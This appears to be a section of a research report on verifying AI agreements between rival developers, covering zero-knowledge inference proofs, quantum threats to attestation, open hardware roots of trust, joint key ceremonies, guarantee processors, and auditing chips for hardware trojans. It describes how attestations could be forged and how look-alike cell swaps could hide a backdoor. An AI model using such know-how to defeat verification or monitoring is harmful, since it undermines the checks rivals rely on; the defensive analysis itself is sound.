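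The equations need equally careful review. In the earlier example, 140 leaves the same remainder as 39 when divided by 101, so the false output (16, 140) passes the check no matter which random numbers the verifier picks. The equations must also restrict every number to a range where this can't happen. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves for each operation that the true values stay below it.

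The same error can occur, less obviously, in the look-up tables for rounding and similar operations. The usual method counts how often each entry appears but keeps only the remainder after dividing by p, so a false entry repeated exactly p times would count as zero. One 16,384-token reply in Sable involves about 700 billion look-ups, far more than p, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most about a billion. An auditor who checked the method only on small models would never run into the problem.

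Some proof systems also need a *trusted setup*, a one-time procedure that creates a secret number. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs, much as a chip vendor can forge reports with its root key. Usually, several people contribute random numbers and then destroy them, which keeps the secret safe if at least one of them is honest. This works well for two rivals, because each can take part and needs to trust only itself. They can also choose a system without a trusted setup, such as Sable or FlashProve. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes another, demonstrated on a DeepSeek model.

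Rounding is harder to solve, because the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Graphics processors calculate with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can depend on the order of additions. Most proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, the figures are 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the differences may not matter much on average, but they could matter for a model close to the limit.

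The same differences make it harder to show that the tested model is the one on sale. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants thought proving which version of a model is running looked feasible with current methods. The Chinese developer could collect answers through an anonymous subscription and later demand proofs for 300 of them. If the US developer proved one answer in 10,000, its computing bill would rise by about 0.7%. But if the ordinary model matches the whole-number version on 93.2% of tokens, and the mismatches are independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match throughout, so an honest developer would fail almost every check.

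The US developer could avoid this by selling the whole-number version to everyone, which might make its product slightly worse. Song's approach proves the ordinary floating-point computation within a tolerance for rounding. Neither is close to commercial use. There are no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

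### Which signatures and proofs a quantum computer would break

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key for the two most common kinds of signature, RSA and elliptic-curve. Nobody is known to have built one. Anyone who had one could certify false chips as easily as the vendor can, without help from the vendor or its government.

| Part of the scheme | What it relies on | Effect of a large quantum computer |
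|---|---|---|
| Intel and Hygon attestation reports | Elliptic curves | Anyone with the computer could forge them |
| AMD attestation reports | Elliptic curves, with RSA for the vendor's own certificates | Anyone with the computer could forge them |
| zkLLM's proofs | Elliptic curves | Anyone with the computer could forge them |
| FlashProve's and Sable's proofs | Hash functions | No practical attack known |
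| ML-DSA, a newer US signature standard | Lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions | No practical attack known |

Anthropic raised concern about lattice cryptography at the end of November 2026, when it published a quantum attack, found by one of its unreleased models, on some related lattice problems. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The Record reported that week that Britain's cyber security agency had confirmed separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods because of those discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

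The two developers can't tell from this which signatures are at risk. The Chinese developer has more reason to worry, since the American and British governments apparently know something about current cryptography that it doesn't. A proof system that relies only on hash functions would be the prudent choice. Each developer could also countersign every result with a hash-based signature, which NIST has standardised. The countersignature would protect the record of a test, but it wouldn't make a forged attestation report true.

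Keeping weights secret from future quantum computers is more urgent than preventing forgery, because a rival that records encrypted weights today can wait years for a computer that breaks the encryption. A report or proof from 2026 remains good evidence if both sides kept dated copies from before anyone could forge one. The US developer doesn't have to send its weights if it uses a zero-knowledge proof. If it sends them to a protected machine instead, it should first encrypt the key to them with both an older and a quantum-resistant method, so that an attacker has to break both.

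## Building a root of trust from open designs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the vendor's signature on a test score. But the two developers still need hardware they both trust if they want to hide the test questions from the prover or look for undeclared training. Since each has good reason to distrust the other's vendors, they might prefer a root of trust whose design anyone can read. Engineers have worked on such designs for years, and one design began shipping in laptops in March 2026.

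### What "open" covers

Even if a chip's design is published, rivals may still have to take a lot on trust. Engineers begin with an *architecture*, a written account of what the chip should do, and then write a *circuit description*, code that specifies its logic. Design tools translate the code into a layout of gates and wires, and a factory etches the layout into silicon. Someone also has to write the firmware and create the keys. A rigged design tool could add a circuit that isn't in the published code, much as a rigged compiler can add instructions to a program.

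The table compares two of the best-established open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, at each of these six layers.

| Layer | OpenTitan, a separate security chip | Caliptra, a block inside a larger chip |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Public | Public |
| Circuit description | Public, apart from some analogue and memory parts | Public for the core, but the vendor adds memory, fuses and a noise source |
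| Firmware | Public | Public for the block, but not for the rest of the chip |
| Design tools | Mostly commercial | The vendor's choice |
| Factory process | Confidential | Confidential |
| Key creation | The maker creates the first identity, and an owner can take control of updates | The vendor certifies the first identity |

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks now contain the first OpenTitan chip, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, and that Google's data centres should follow later in the year. Anyone may buy the chip or manufacture their own. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of the design. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked the finished silicon, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the results led to several improvements.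 The institute worked with Google and Nuvoton, so rival AI developers would want to repeat the attacks with their own people. lowRISC, the non-profit that hosts the project, expects to publish the second generation's design in stages until mid-2027, according to its *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026).

*Tropic Square launches industry's first open secure element* (West, 2025) reports that a smaller chip, TROPIC01, went on sale in February 2025 for products such as cryptocurrency wallets. Its maker, Tropic Square, is Czech, and CNX Software's *Tropic Square TROPIC01 is an auditable, open architecture, tamper-proof RISC-V secure element* (2025) suggests it to European manufacturers who distrust American and Chinese security chips. Tropic Square calls the chip auditable and its architecture open, but those terms could cover anything from published manuals to the complete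 circuit description, so the two developers should ask which files they would get at each layer. TROPIC01 is also a helper for another chip, so it can sign a statement about what a server has loaded, but another component has to measure what was loaded.

The more ambitious Project Sovereign is building chips that, according to Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML*, would let users confirm that the silicon runs exactly as intended without trusting the manufacturer. The chips aren't finished, so they can't help with a test in the near future.

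Newer projects are extending open designs to larger chips. In May the standards body GlobalPlatform (2026) launched Pavona, which includes a root of trust made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process for chips assembled from several pieces of silicon. Halfacree's *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave* describes a project running until March 2028 that combines a modified OpenTitan with a larger open processor. Even this larger design is meant for jobs such as managing keys. None of these designs could run a large language model, so the test itself would still run on closed chips.

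The factory is the hardest layer to open. A chip designer needs a *process design kit*, the rules and component models for a particular production line, and factories normally supply it under a confidentiality agreement. *Towards a More Open Secure Element Chip*, an older post from bunnie studios, explains that an open kit backed by Google covered only processes of 90 to 180 nanometres, while the security chip it discusses was planned for 22. The two developers could use one of these older processes so that both can read every file. Their chip would be larger and slower, which might be acceptable if it only signs reports.

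### An open block inside a closed processor

Caliptra is the open design closest to the chips that would run a compliance test, because Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 to put a root of trust inside such chips. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server processors. The Caliptra block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, so the open part would be about 0.03% of a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100, which measures 814 square millimetres.

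A small open block is not enough on its own if important functions run outside it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes a design in which the surrounding chip's own root of trust sends measurements to Caliptra, which records them. If that closed part sends the hash of approved firmware while running something else, the signed report will be false even though Caliptra has worked correctly. Version 2 reduces this risk by having Caliptra load some of the other firmware itself. But closed circuits still encrypt the memory, keep virtual machines apart, and control the power and clock signals that Caliptra needs.

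A buyer can't easily tell whether the vendor copied the block faithfully, either. CHIPS Alliance wants vendors to adopt the code without changes, but its specification explicitly excludes how they integrate it into "backend work", the stage that produces the layout. A certification programme might help, but CHIPS Alliance was still only exploring one in *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*. The vendor could also bypass the chip and certify a false key on a laptop.

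Chinese developers have little say in the design. Anyone may contribute code, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three of these American firms can settle a dispute. The licence would let a Chinese developer make its own version, but AMD wouldn't have to put that version in a processor.

Caliptra is still useful, because outsiders can find accidental faults in it and one careful review covers the same code in several vendors' chips. It improves security for a US developer that already trusts AMD, but changes little for a Chinese verifier that distrusts AMD.

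### Creating a key that no vendor has seen

Even if the developers find an open chip they both accept, somebody still has to create its private key, and Intel's and AMD's practices show how easily a vendor can end up able to compute it. This risk remains even if the chip generates the key from its own random numbers and releases only the public half, because a dishonest maker could build a generator that encrypts the chip's serial number with a secret the maker keeps. The output would pass every statistical test, and the maker could recompute every key.

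Publishing the generator's design doesn't fully solve this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. They recommend that rivals review a design together and justify every choice, or design the part jointly from scratch.

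A *joint key ceremony* makes the generator matter much less, by mixing in random numbers from both developers. It could go like this:

1. The chip generates a random number s and outputs its hash, so that it can't change s later.
2. The US developer enters a random number a and the Chinese developer a random number b, each from its own device and out of the other's sight.
3. The chip derives its private key from k = H(s ‖ a ‖ b) and outputs the public key.
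4. Both developers sign the public key, and their verifiers accept only keys with both signatures.
5. Each developer destroys its copy of the number it entered.

Even if the maker knows s and gives it to the US developer, the two of them can't compute k without b. As with a proof system's trusted setup, each developer needs to trust only itself.

A rigged chip could ignore a and b and use a key its maker already has. To catch this, the developers can run the ceremony on a batch of chips and only then choose some at random to output s. Each developer reveals its own number for those chips, and both recompute the public keys. If half the chips are rigged, ten checks will miss all of them about one time in a thousand. The checked chips need new keys afterwards, since everyone now knows the old ones.

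The ceremony doesn't show that a chip will keep its key secret later. A hidden circuit could still leak the key through signatures that look random. The procedure is also laborious. At five minutes per chip, it would take three hours for a test cluster with 36 chips and about 21 working weeks for a data centre with 10,000.

Commercial chips don't offer such a ceremony, but the industry is working on a specification that would help. It lets a data centre's operator install its own identity certificates, independent of the vendor's, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a talk on it by engineers from Google and AMD. The chip generates a new key pair and signs a request that ties the new key to its existing identity and its measured software. If both developers watched this happen and afterwards accepted only the new key, the vendor couldn't simply certify an imaginary chip later. The developers would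 still need to know how the chip generates the new key, because if the key is derived from a secret the vendor knows, the vendor could compute it.

A chip can also derive its key from random variations in manufacturing. When certain memory cells receive power, each tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. A circuit that turns such differences into a secret is called a *physically unclonable function* (PUF). The chip recreates the secret every time it starts, so an attacker who opens a switched-off chip finds no stored key.

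The cells don't always produce the same value, so the chip has to correct errors. If each cell is wrong 10% of the time and the chip takes a majority vote of 15 cells for each bit, a given bit will be wrong about once in 30,000 starts. A 256-bit key will then fail at slightly under 1% of starts, so real designs need stronger error correction.

Axiado already sells a server control chip that contains Caliptra and derives its identity from a PUF. PUFs protect better against thieves than against a dishonest manufacturer, who could read the cells during factory testing, or store an ordinary secret and call it a PUF. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) therefore combines PUFs with open designs and imaging of the finished chip. One effort to build a signing chip around a PUF is a four-year programme, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state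 of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. A full protected processor of this kind still needs a feasibility study.

### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

The developers could put a small open chip next to a closed accelerator instead of waiting for an open one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose this design, which they call *flexHEG*, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, and all the accelerator's data and instructions would pass through that processor. It could sign statements about the accelerator's work, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

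*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a whole cluster could count its operations. Every guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate total for each accelerator that contributed to its data, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The recipient merges the logs by keeping the higher total for each accelerator, which prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate totals, the merged log gives the correct count of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

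This method could also make it harder to pass off a secret model's answers as ordinary training data. Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, a developer could use outside data only after an auditor vouched for it or after a delay of months. A three-month delay wouldn't stop a patient developer, but a long training run split into ten stages would take at least 30 months. The count still can't include accelerators without a guarantee processor.

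The guarantee processor's firmware would contain the rules and accept an update only if at least k of n approved parties have signed it. Two rivals would choose k = 2 and n = 2, so that neither can change the rules alone. Adding a neutral party and accepting any two of three signatures would prevent deadlock, but it would also let the neutral party and one developer overrule the other. The developers have to be careful with updates that change the list of signers, because one such update could permanently remove these protections.

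Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee processor is easier to audit than an accelerator because it can be smaller, simpler and less optimized for speed. Its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Older factories, which both the United States and China have, could also produce it. The Chinese developer could then have a device made in China from a design that the US developer has read, which isn't possible with an NVIDIA accelerator.

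### Tapping the cables

A *network tap* is even simpler. On an optical cable, a splitter diverts part of the light to a second machine. The copy travels in one direction, so the tap can't alter or stop the traffic. The training-verification scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses such a tap to hash the traffic.

Hashing makes the amount of data manageable. A fast network card carries 800 gigabits per second, or about 8.6 petabytes a day. If the tap reduces each megabyte to a 32-byte hash, it stores only about 276 gigabytes a day. Encrypted traffic can still be checked, because the developer can commit to its keys in advance and use them later to show what a selected message contained.

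However, a tap can't capture traffic that stays inside a server or a tightly connected rack, and racks are getting bigger. NVIDIA's NVL72 links 72 accelerators without using the outside network. If each can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that, one rack reaches the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 200 days. With a limit that strict, the developers also need to monitor activity inside the rack.

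| Device | What it can observe | Could it stop the accelerator? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Traffic between servers or racks | No | Blind to work inside a rack |
| Replacement server-management module | Power use, and perhaps accelerator memory | Yes, by switching off the server | The holder may be able to fake its readings |
| Replacement network card | Outside traffic, and perhaps accelerator memory | It could cut the accelerator off from the network | Has to keep up with very fast traffic |
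| Guarantee processor built into the accelerator | Potentially everything that enters or leaves | Yes | Needs the vendor's help and years of preparation |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for a project that doesn't have an accelerator vendor's full cooperation. The card sits on the main path between servers, and some cloud companies fit their own cards. A data centre would still have to adapt its network software, which could be expensive.

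### How long it would take and what it would cost

Petrie and Aarne's estimates make fitting new devices to existing accelerators look considerably faster than replacing the accelerators.

| Approach | Estimated time | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosures for existing accelerators | 1–3 years | Engineers adapt known methods |
| Full flexHEG system added to existing accelerators | 2–4 years | Integration proves straightforward |
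| flexHEG built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | The vendor cooperates from the start |

The last range includes one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. The second estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has been. If growth slowed, the old chips would remain useful for longer. On these estimates, a vendor that began today might finish between mid-2030 and late 2034, compared with late 2028 to late 2030 for a retrofit.

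They estimate that developing a working retrofit would cost $10–100 million. Their estimates for its four main parts total 42 to 92 or more person-years, excluding the work of combining them into one system. Replacing the chips in a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would cost $300 million, assuming $30,000 per chip. That is three times the highest estimate for developing the retrofit, whose design other data centres could also use.

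Each accelerator would also need its own hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate a 1–2% increase in the price of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support. On $300 million of accelerators, those limits would be $3–6 million, $15 million and $60 million. These figures describe what buyers might accept, not what the devices would cost.

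The time estimates are rough, and the estimate of 2–4 years for a retrofit depends heavily on how easily the parts fit into modern servers. An early prototype measures an accelerator's power use, which is much simpler than following its calculations. The developers don't need any of this to test a single model, because a small, jointly guarded cluster would be enough. The case for a retrofit is much stronger if their agreement limits training.

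### Bandwidth, tampering and the off switch

A slow chip can't inspect everything a fast one does. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the accelerator's own, respectively. This is a reason to put the device further from the accelerator, where it has less traffic to process, although it can also observe less of what the accelerator does.

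The guarantee processor only has to check a sample of the accelerator's work, however. Suppose the accelerator reports the results of a large matrix multiplication, and each result combines 8,192 pairs of numbers. Rechecking one result takes about 16,000 simple operations, so a security chip that performs 100 million per second could in theory recheck 6,000 results per second. If 1% of the results were wrong, 300 checks would probably find an error, and they would take half a minute even if slow memory limited the chip to ten checks per second. The chip could also leave encryption to faster hardware while keeping control of the keys.

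Reliable access to the data is a bigger problem than speed. A device that reads the accelerator's memory through several other components may receive false values if the holder controls one of them. NVIDIA's confidential mode also currently blocks such reads, so a data centre couldn't use both protections together unless NVIDIA changed the design.

The enclosure has to keep out a prover with plenty of time and money. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices had the highest US government rating for resistance to tampering. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. Designers can strengthen an enclosure by running a fine conductive mesh through its walls and deriving the chip's key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that cutting the wall destroys the key. Recreating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. An attacker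 might also read the key as it passes through the chip's circuits.

Cooling and repairs also complicate the enclosure. A modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall or carry heat across it. Enclosing a whole rack is easier than enclosing each accelerator, but nobody should open the enclosure once it is sealed. If 2% of accelerators fail each year, a rack of 72 has a 23% chance of a year without a failure. The developers would have to install spares and accept a gradual loss of capacity. A single breach would also expose every accelerator inside.

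Chinese developers are likely to object most to the possible off switch. In the version of flexHEG that enforces rules, a guarantee processor blocks its accelerator unless the owner regularly installs an update, for instance every three months. If both rivals have to sign each update, either one can shut down the other's accelerators by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne discuss a permanent fallback that would let the chips keep running at reduced speed. If someone found a flaw in the fallback, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

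Some designs would also destroy the accelerator when they detect tampering, by sending a surge of voltage through it or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but a faulty sensor could still destroy an expensive chip.

The two developers can avoid most of this because they only want evidence of what has happened. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that reveals tampering is then enough, and updates can be voluntary, since each signed statement shows which set of rules it covers. The agreement should leave out operating licences, compulsory updates and self-destruction. Even then, if all the accelerator's data must pass through a guarantee processor, a fault or hidden trigger could stop the data. A developer that fears being switched off would do better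 to start with a tap on its cables.

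## Auditing chips jointly, from design files to sampled devices

Even if the two developers agree on an open design for the chip that signs their test results, each still needs to know that the design files contain no backdoor and that the factory built the chips to match them. The developers could check both by auditing the chips together, from the design files to the sealed boxes.

### From the design files to the sealed chips

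*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work on each layer of a machine into four tasks. Someone has to disclose the design, confirm that the device follows it, search for vulnerabilities, and fix or avoid whatever turns up. These precautions matter most when an untrusted supplier made the hardware and the prover operates it. For a chip, the audit could go like this:

1. Both developers agree on the design files and keep a hash of them. The files include the circuit description, the *netlist* (a list of the logic cells and their connections), the layout for the factory and the start-up code built permanently into the chip.
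2. Engineers from each side review the design for backdoors and accidental flaws.
3. At the factory, people from both sides check the layout's hash before anyone makes the masks, the stencils that carry the pattern onto the silicon. They then count the wafers.
4. Once the whole batch is finished and under guard, the developers pick chips from it at random.
5. A laboratory strips the chosen chips down and photographs them with an electron microscope.
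6. Software compares the photographs with the layout, and the layout with the netlist.
7. Both sides seal the other chips, record their identities and track them until installation.

The reviewers in step 2 have to be unusually suspicious. Most research on hardware security assumes that the designer is honest and the factory might not be, but a Chinese developer auditing an American chip distrusts the designer too. Its engineers would have to trace how an open root of trust connects to the chip's other circuits, since it could be a decoy that they don't use. They would also need to photograph the memory that holds the first start-up code, because that code measures itself and a malicious version could report the expected hash.

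In step 6, the auditors could instead rerun the design tools and check whether they get the same layout. But the tools don't always give the same result twice, and running them on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

For step 7, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests counting chips at the factory or by inspecting data centres, then using cameras to check that they stay in place. Inspectors could also look inside packaged chips with a technique that the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed. According to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, the technique can't show individual cells, but it might reveal a substitute chip if its layout was visibly different.

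### Finding 40 altered cells among 3.4 million

The best public test of steps 5 and 6 is in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They searched four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres) for changes to *standard cells*, the small ready-made groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation.

Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead. He made ten changes per chip, and his colleagues had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

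The researchers milled away the back of each chip, dissolved the remaining silicon and photographed the lowest layer. Their software then looked for logic cells where the design file showed only filler. It also compared each logic cell with a reference picture of the cell type named in the file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
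| Area photographed | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Time to photograph it | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, which one person could check in about nine hours at a minute each. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells.

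All three misses were on the newest chip, which is a bad sign for auditing modern processors. Puschner and colleagues thought a better microscope and better software would probably help.

### Changes that escape the microscope

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same photographs to test whether sharper pictures would be enough. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the *vias*, vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Two cells score 1 if all their dots coincide, and 0.75 if only 12 of 16 do.

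Some cells with different functions had identical dots. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none, with its closest pair scoring 0.97. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. For example, one cell might output 1 when its two inputs differ and the other when they match, so swapping them inverts the output.

Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer chip generations. Their method found every change in the original test, although it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. But Moos had made his changes at random places, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike.

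To show what such an attacker could do, the researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre one, disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the firmware checks. They simulated these chips but never manufactured them. This backdoor would be fairly easy to notice, because the chip would allow every forbidden request. A backdoor that waited for a secret trigger would need many more altered cells.

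If the developers control the design, they can fix this by telling the design software not to use any of the nine cell types that make up the five look-alike pairs. In the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, this increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert a forbidden cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. The developers can't do this for an NVIDIA accelerator that is already on sale.

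A factory can also change the *doping*, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves, without moving any visible part. Some microscope techniques reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

Comparing a chip with its layout won't expose a backdoor that was in the layout from the start. Puschner and colleagues assumed the original layout could be trusted, but two rivals can't, so they depend heavily on the design review.

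Designers can try to lay out a chip so that an attacker has no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so hardening the layout is worth doing but doesn't replace inspecting the finished chip.

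### From a test chip to an H100

The 28-nanometre test covered slightly less than one square millimetre, while an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of an H100. If the false alarms also grew with the area, there would be about 305,000 of them, and one person would need two and a half working years to check them. The H100's features are much smaller than the test chip's, so the real job would take even longer.

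More equipment would shorten the wait. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a chip can have up to 100 layers and suggests taking a different copy of the chip down to each layer, so that many microscopes can work at once. This works well for finding a change that is in every copy, but poorly for finding a single altered chip, because nobody sees all of that chip's layers.

The auditors could also photograph only the security circuits. A block the size of Caliptra (a quarter of a square millimetre) would take about nine hours per layer at the speed of the 28-nanometre test, but the auditors would miss anything hidden in the surrounding circuits. A partial scan therefore makes more sense for a small, separate security chip than for an accelerator.

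X-rays can produce a three-dimensional picture of a chip without removing its layers one by one. Until recently, the method could show details only down to about 15 nanometres, too coarse for modern transistors, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip.

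The method is still extremely slow for a whole chip. It captures 14,000 resolution elements per second, so if each is a cube 4 nanometres wide, one cubic micrometre takes about 19 minutes. At that rate, imaging a slice one micrometre deep would take almost nine years for a block the size of Caliptra and about 29,000 years for an H100. Some of the same researchers, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, and propose speeding them up by exploiting the regular structure of chips.

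The sharpest X-ray images also require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) says that the chip industry has "no great options" for quick, non-destructive imaging of details below 500 nanometres in laboratories without a synchrotron.

Software may reduce the time researchers need at a synchrotron. In a trial at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, an AI agent used live X-ray images to decide where to scan next and found the boundary between two regions of a chip (MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026)). That could help auditors find a security block quickly, though they would still have to image it.

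None of these experiments tested a current AI chip for a deliberately hidden circuit. If one developer claims to have checked an H100 completely, the other should ask to see the method.

### How many chips to destroy

Electron-microscope checks ruin the chip, so the developers have to draw conclusions about the chips they keep from the ones they destroy. Suppose a fraction f of the chips is altered and the laboratory always recognises an altered one. As with the spot checks of declared computing, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one altered chip is

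P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the developers have to test 299 chips if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The formula is for an unlimited supply. In a real batch, each test leaves fewer untested chips, so slightly fewer tests are enough. The table gives the numbers for a batch of 10,000, again assuming $30,000 per accelerator.

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Value of the chips destroyed |
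|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 294 | $9 million |
| 10 | About 2,588 | $78 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | $285 million |

In the last row, each test has the same small chance of finding the one altered chip, so the developers have to test 95% of the batch. They would be left with 500 chips and a 5% chance that the altered one is among them.

Testing a sample of chips is more likely to catch an attempt to shut down a data centre than an attempt to fake a pass. A few hundred tests would probably reveal the first, because it requires altering a large share of the data centre's chips. A false pass requires only one signing key. If the US developer knows the key in one chip out of 10,000, it can forge a passing report for any model, and testing 299 chips would find that chip only 3% of the time.

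Every chip made with the same masks has the same circuits, and new masks for an advanced chip cost millions of dollars, so a hidden circuit is likely to be in all or much of the batch. If it is in half the chips, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one affected chip. A known key is only a different number stored in an ordinary chip, so imaging probably wouldn't reveal it. The developers should therefore image a handful of chips to look for hidden circuits, and create the keys in a joint ceremony.

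The calculation also assumes that the laboratory never overlooks an alteration. If it overlooked half of them at random, the developers would need 598 tests instead of 299 to find an alteration present in 1% of chips. More tests wouldn't help to find a swap between two cells that look alike, because the laboratory would miss it every time.

For a small test cluster, the developers can afford to destroy a large share of the chips. They could buy 64 accelerators from ordinary stock without telling the vendor what they are for, dismantle 32 chosen at random, worth about $1 million in total, and use the rest. The chance of dismantling at least one altered chip would be 97% if five of the 64 were altered, and 50% if only one was.

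### What earlier joint inspections found

Britain has already run a long inspection of a foreign vendor it didn't fully trust. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw it.

In its 2019 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. The centre's staff had read Huawei's source code but couldn't confirm that the same code was running in the networks, because Huawei's builds weren't reproducible. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

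In 2020 Britain ordered companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A decade of inspection had found many flaws but no proof of sabotage. Britain acted partly because new American sanctions were going to force Huawei to change its chip supply, and British officials no longer thought they could manage the risk. Two AI developers should have reproducible builds before an audit starts, and should agree on what happens if a government cuts off the supply of an audited part.

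Inspecting a nuclear warhead is closer to inspecting a secret AI model, because inspectors must confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments with an *information barrier*, which hides the measurements and shows only a red or green light. The light might indicate, for example, whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. A Russian laboratory in Sarov later built such an instrument in cooperation with American laboratories and demonstrated it in 2009.

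Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. In an exercise two years later, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

These projects showed that rivals, or a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, can build measuring equipment together. They also faced the same problem as the two AI developers. The owner fears that the box will leak the design, and the inspector fears that it will show a false green light. Neither project led to a treaty that relied on its equipment.

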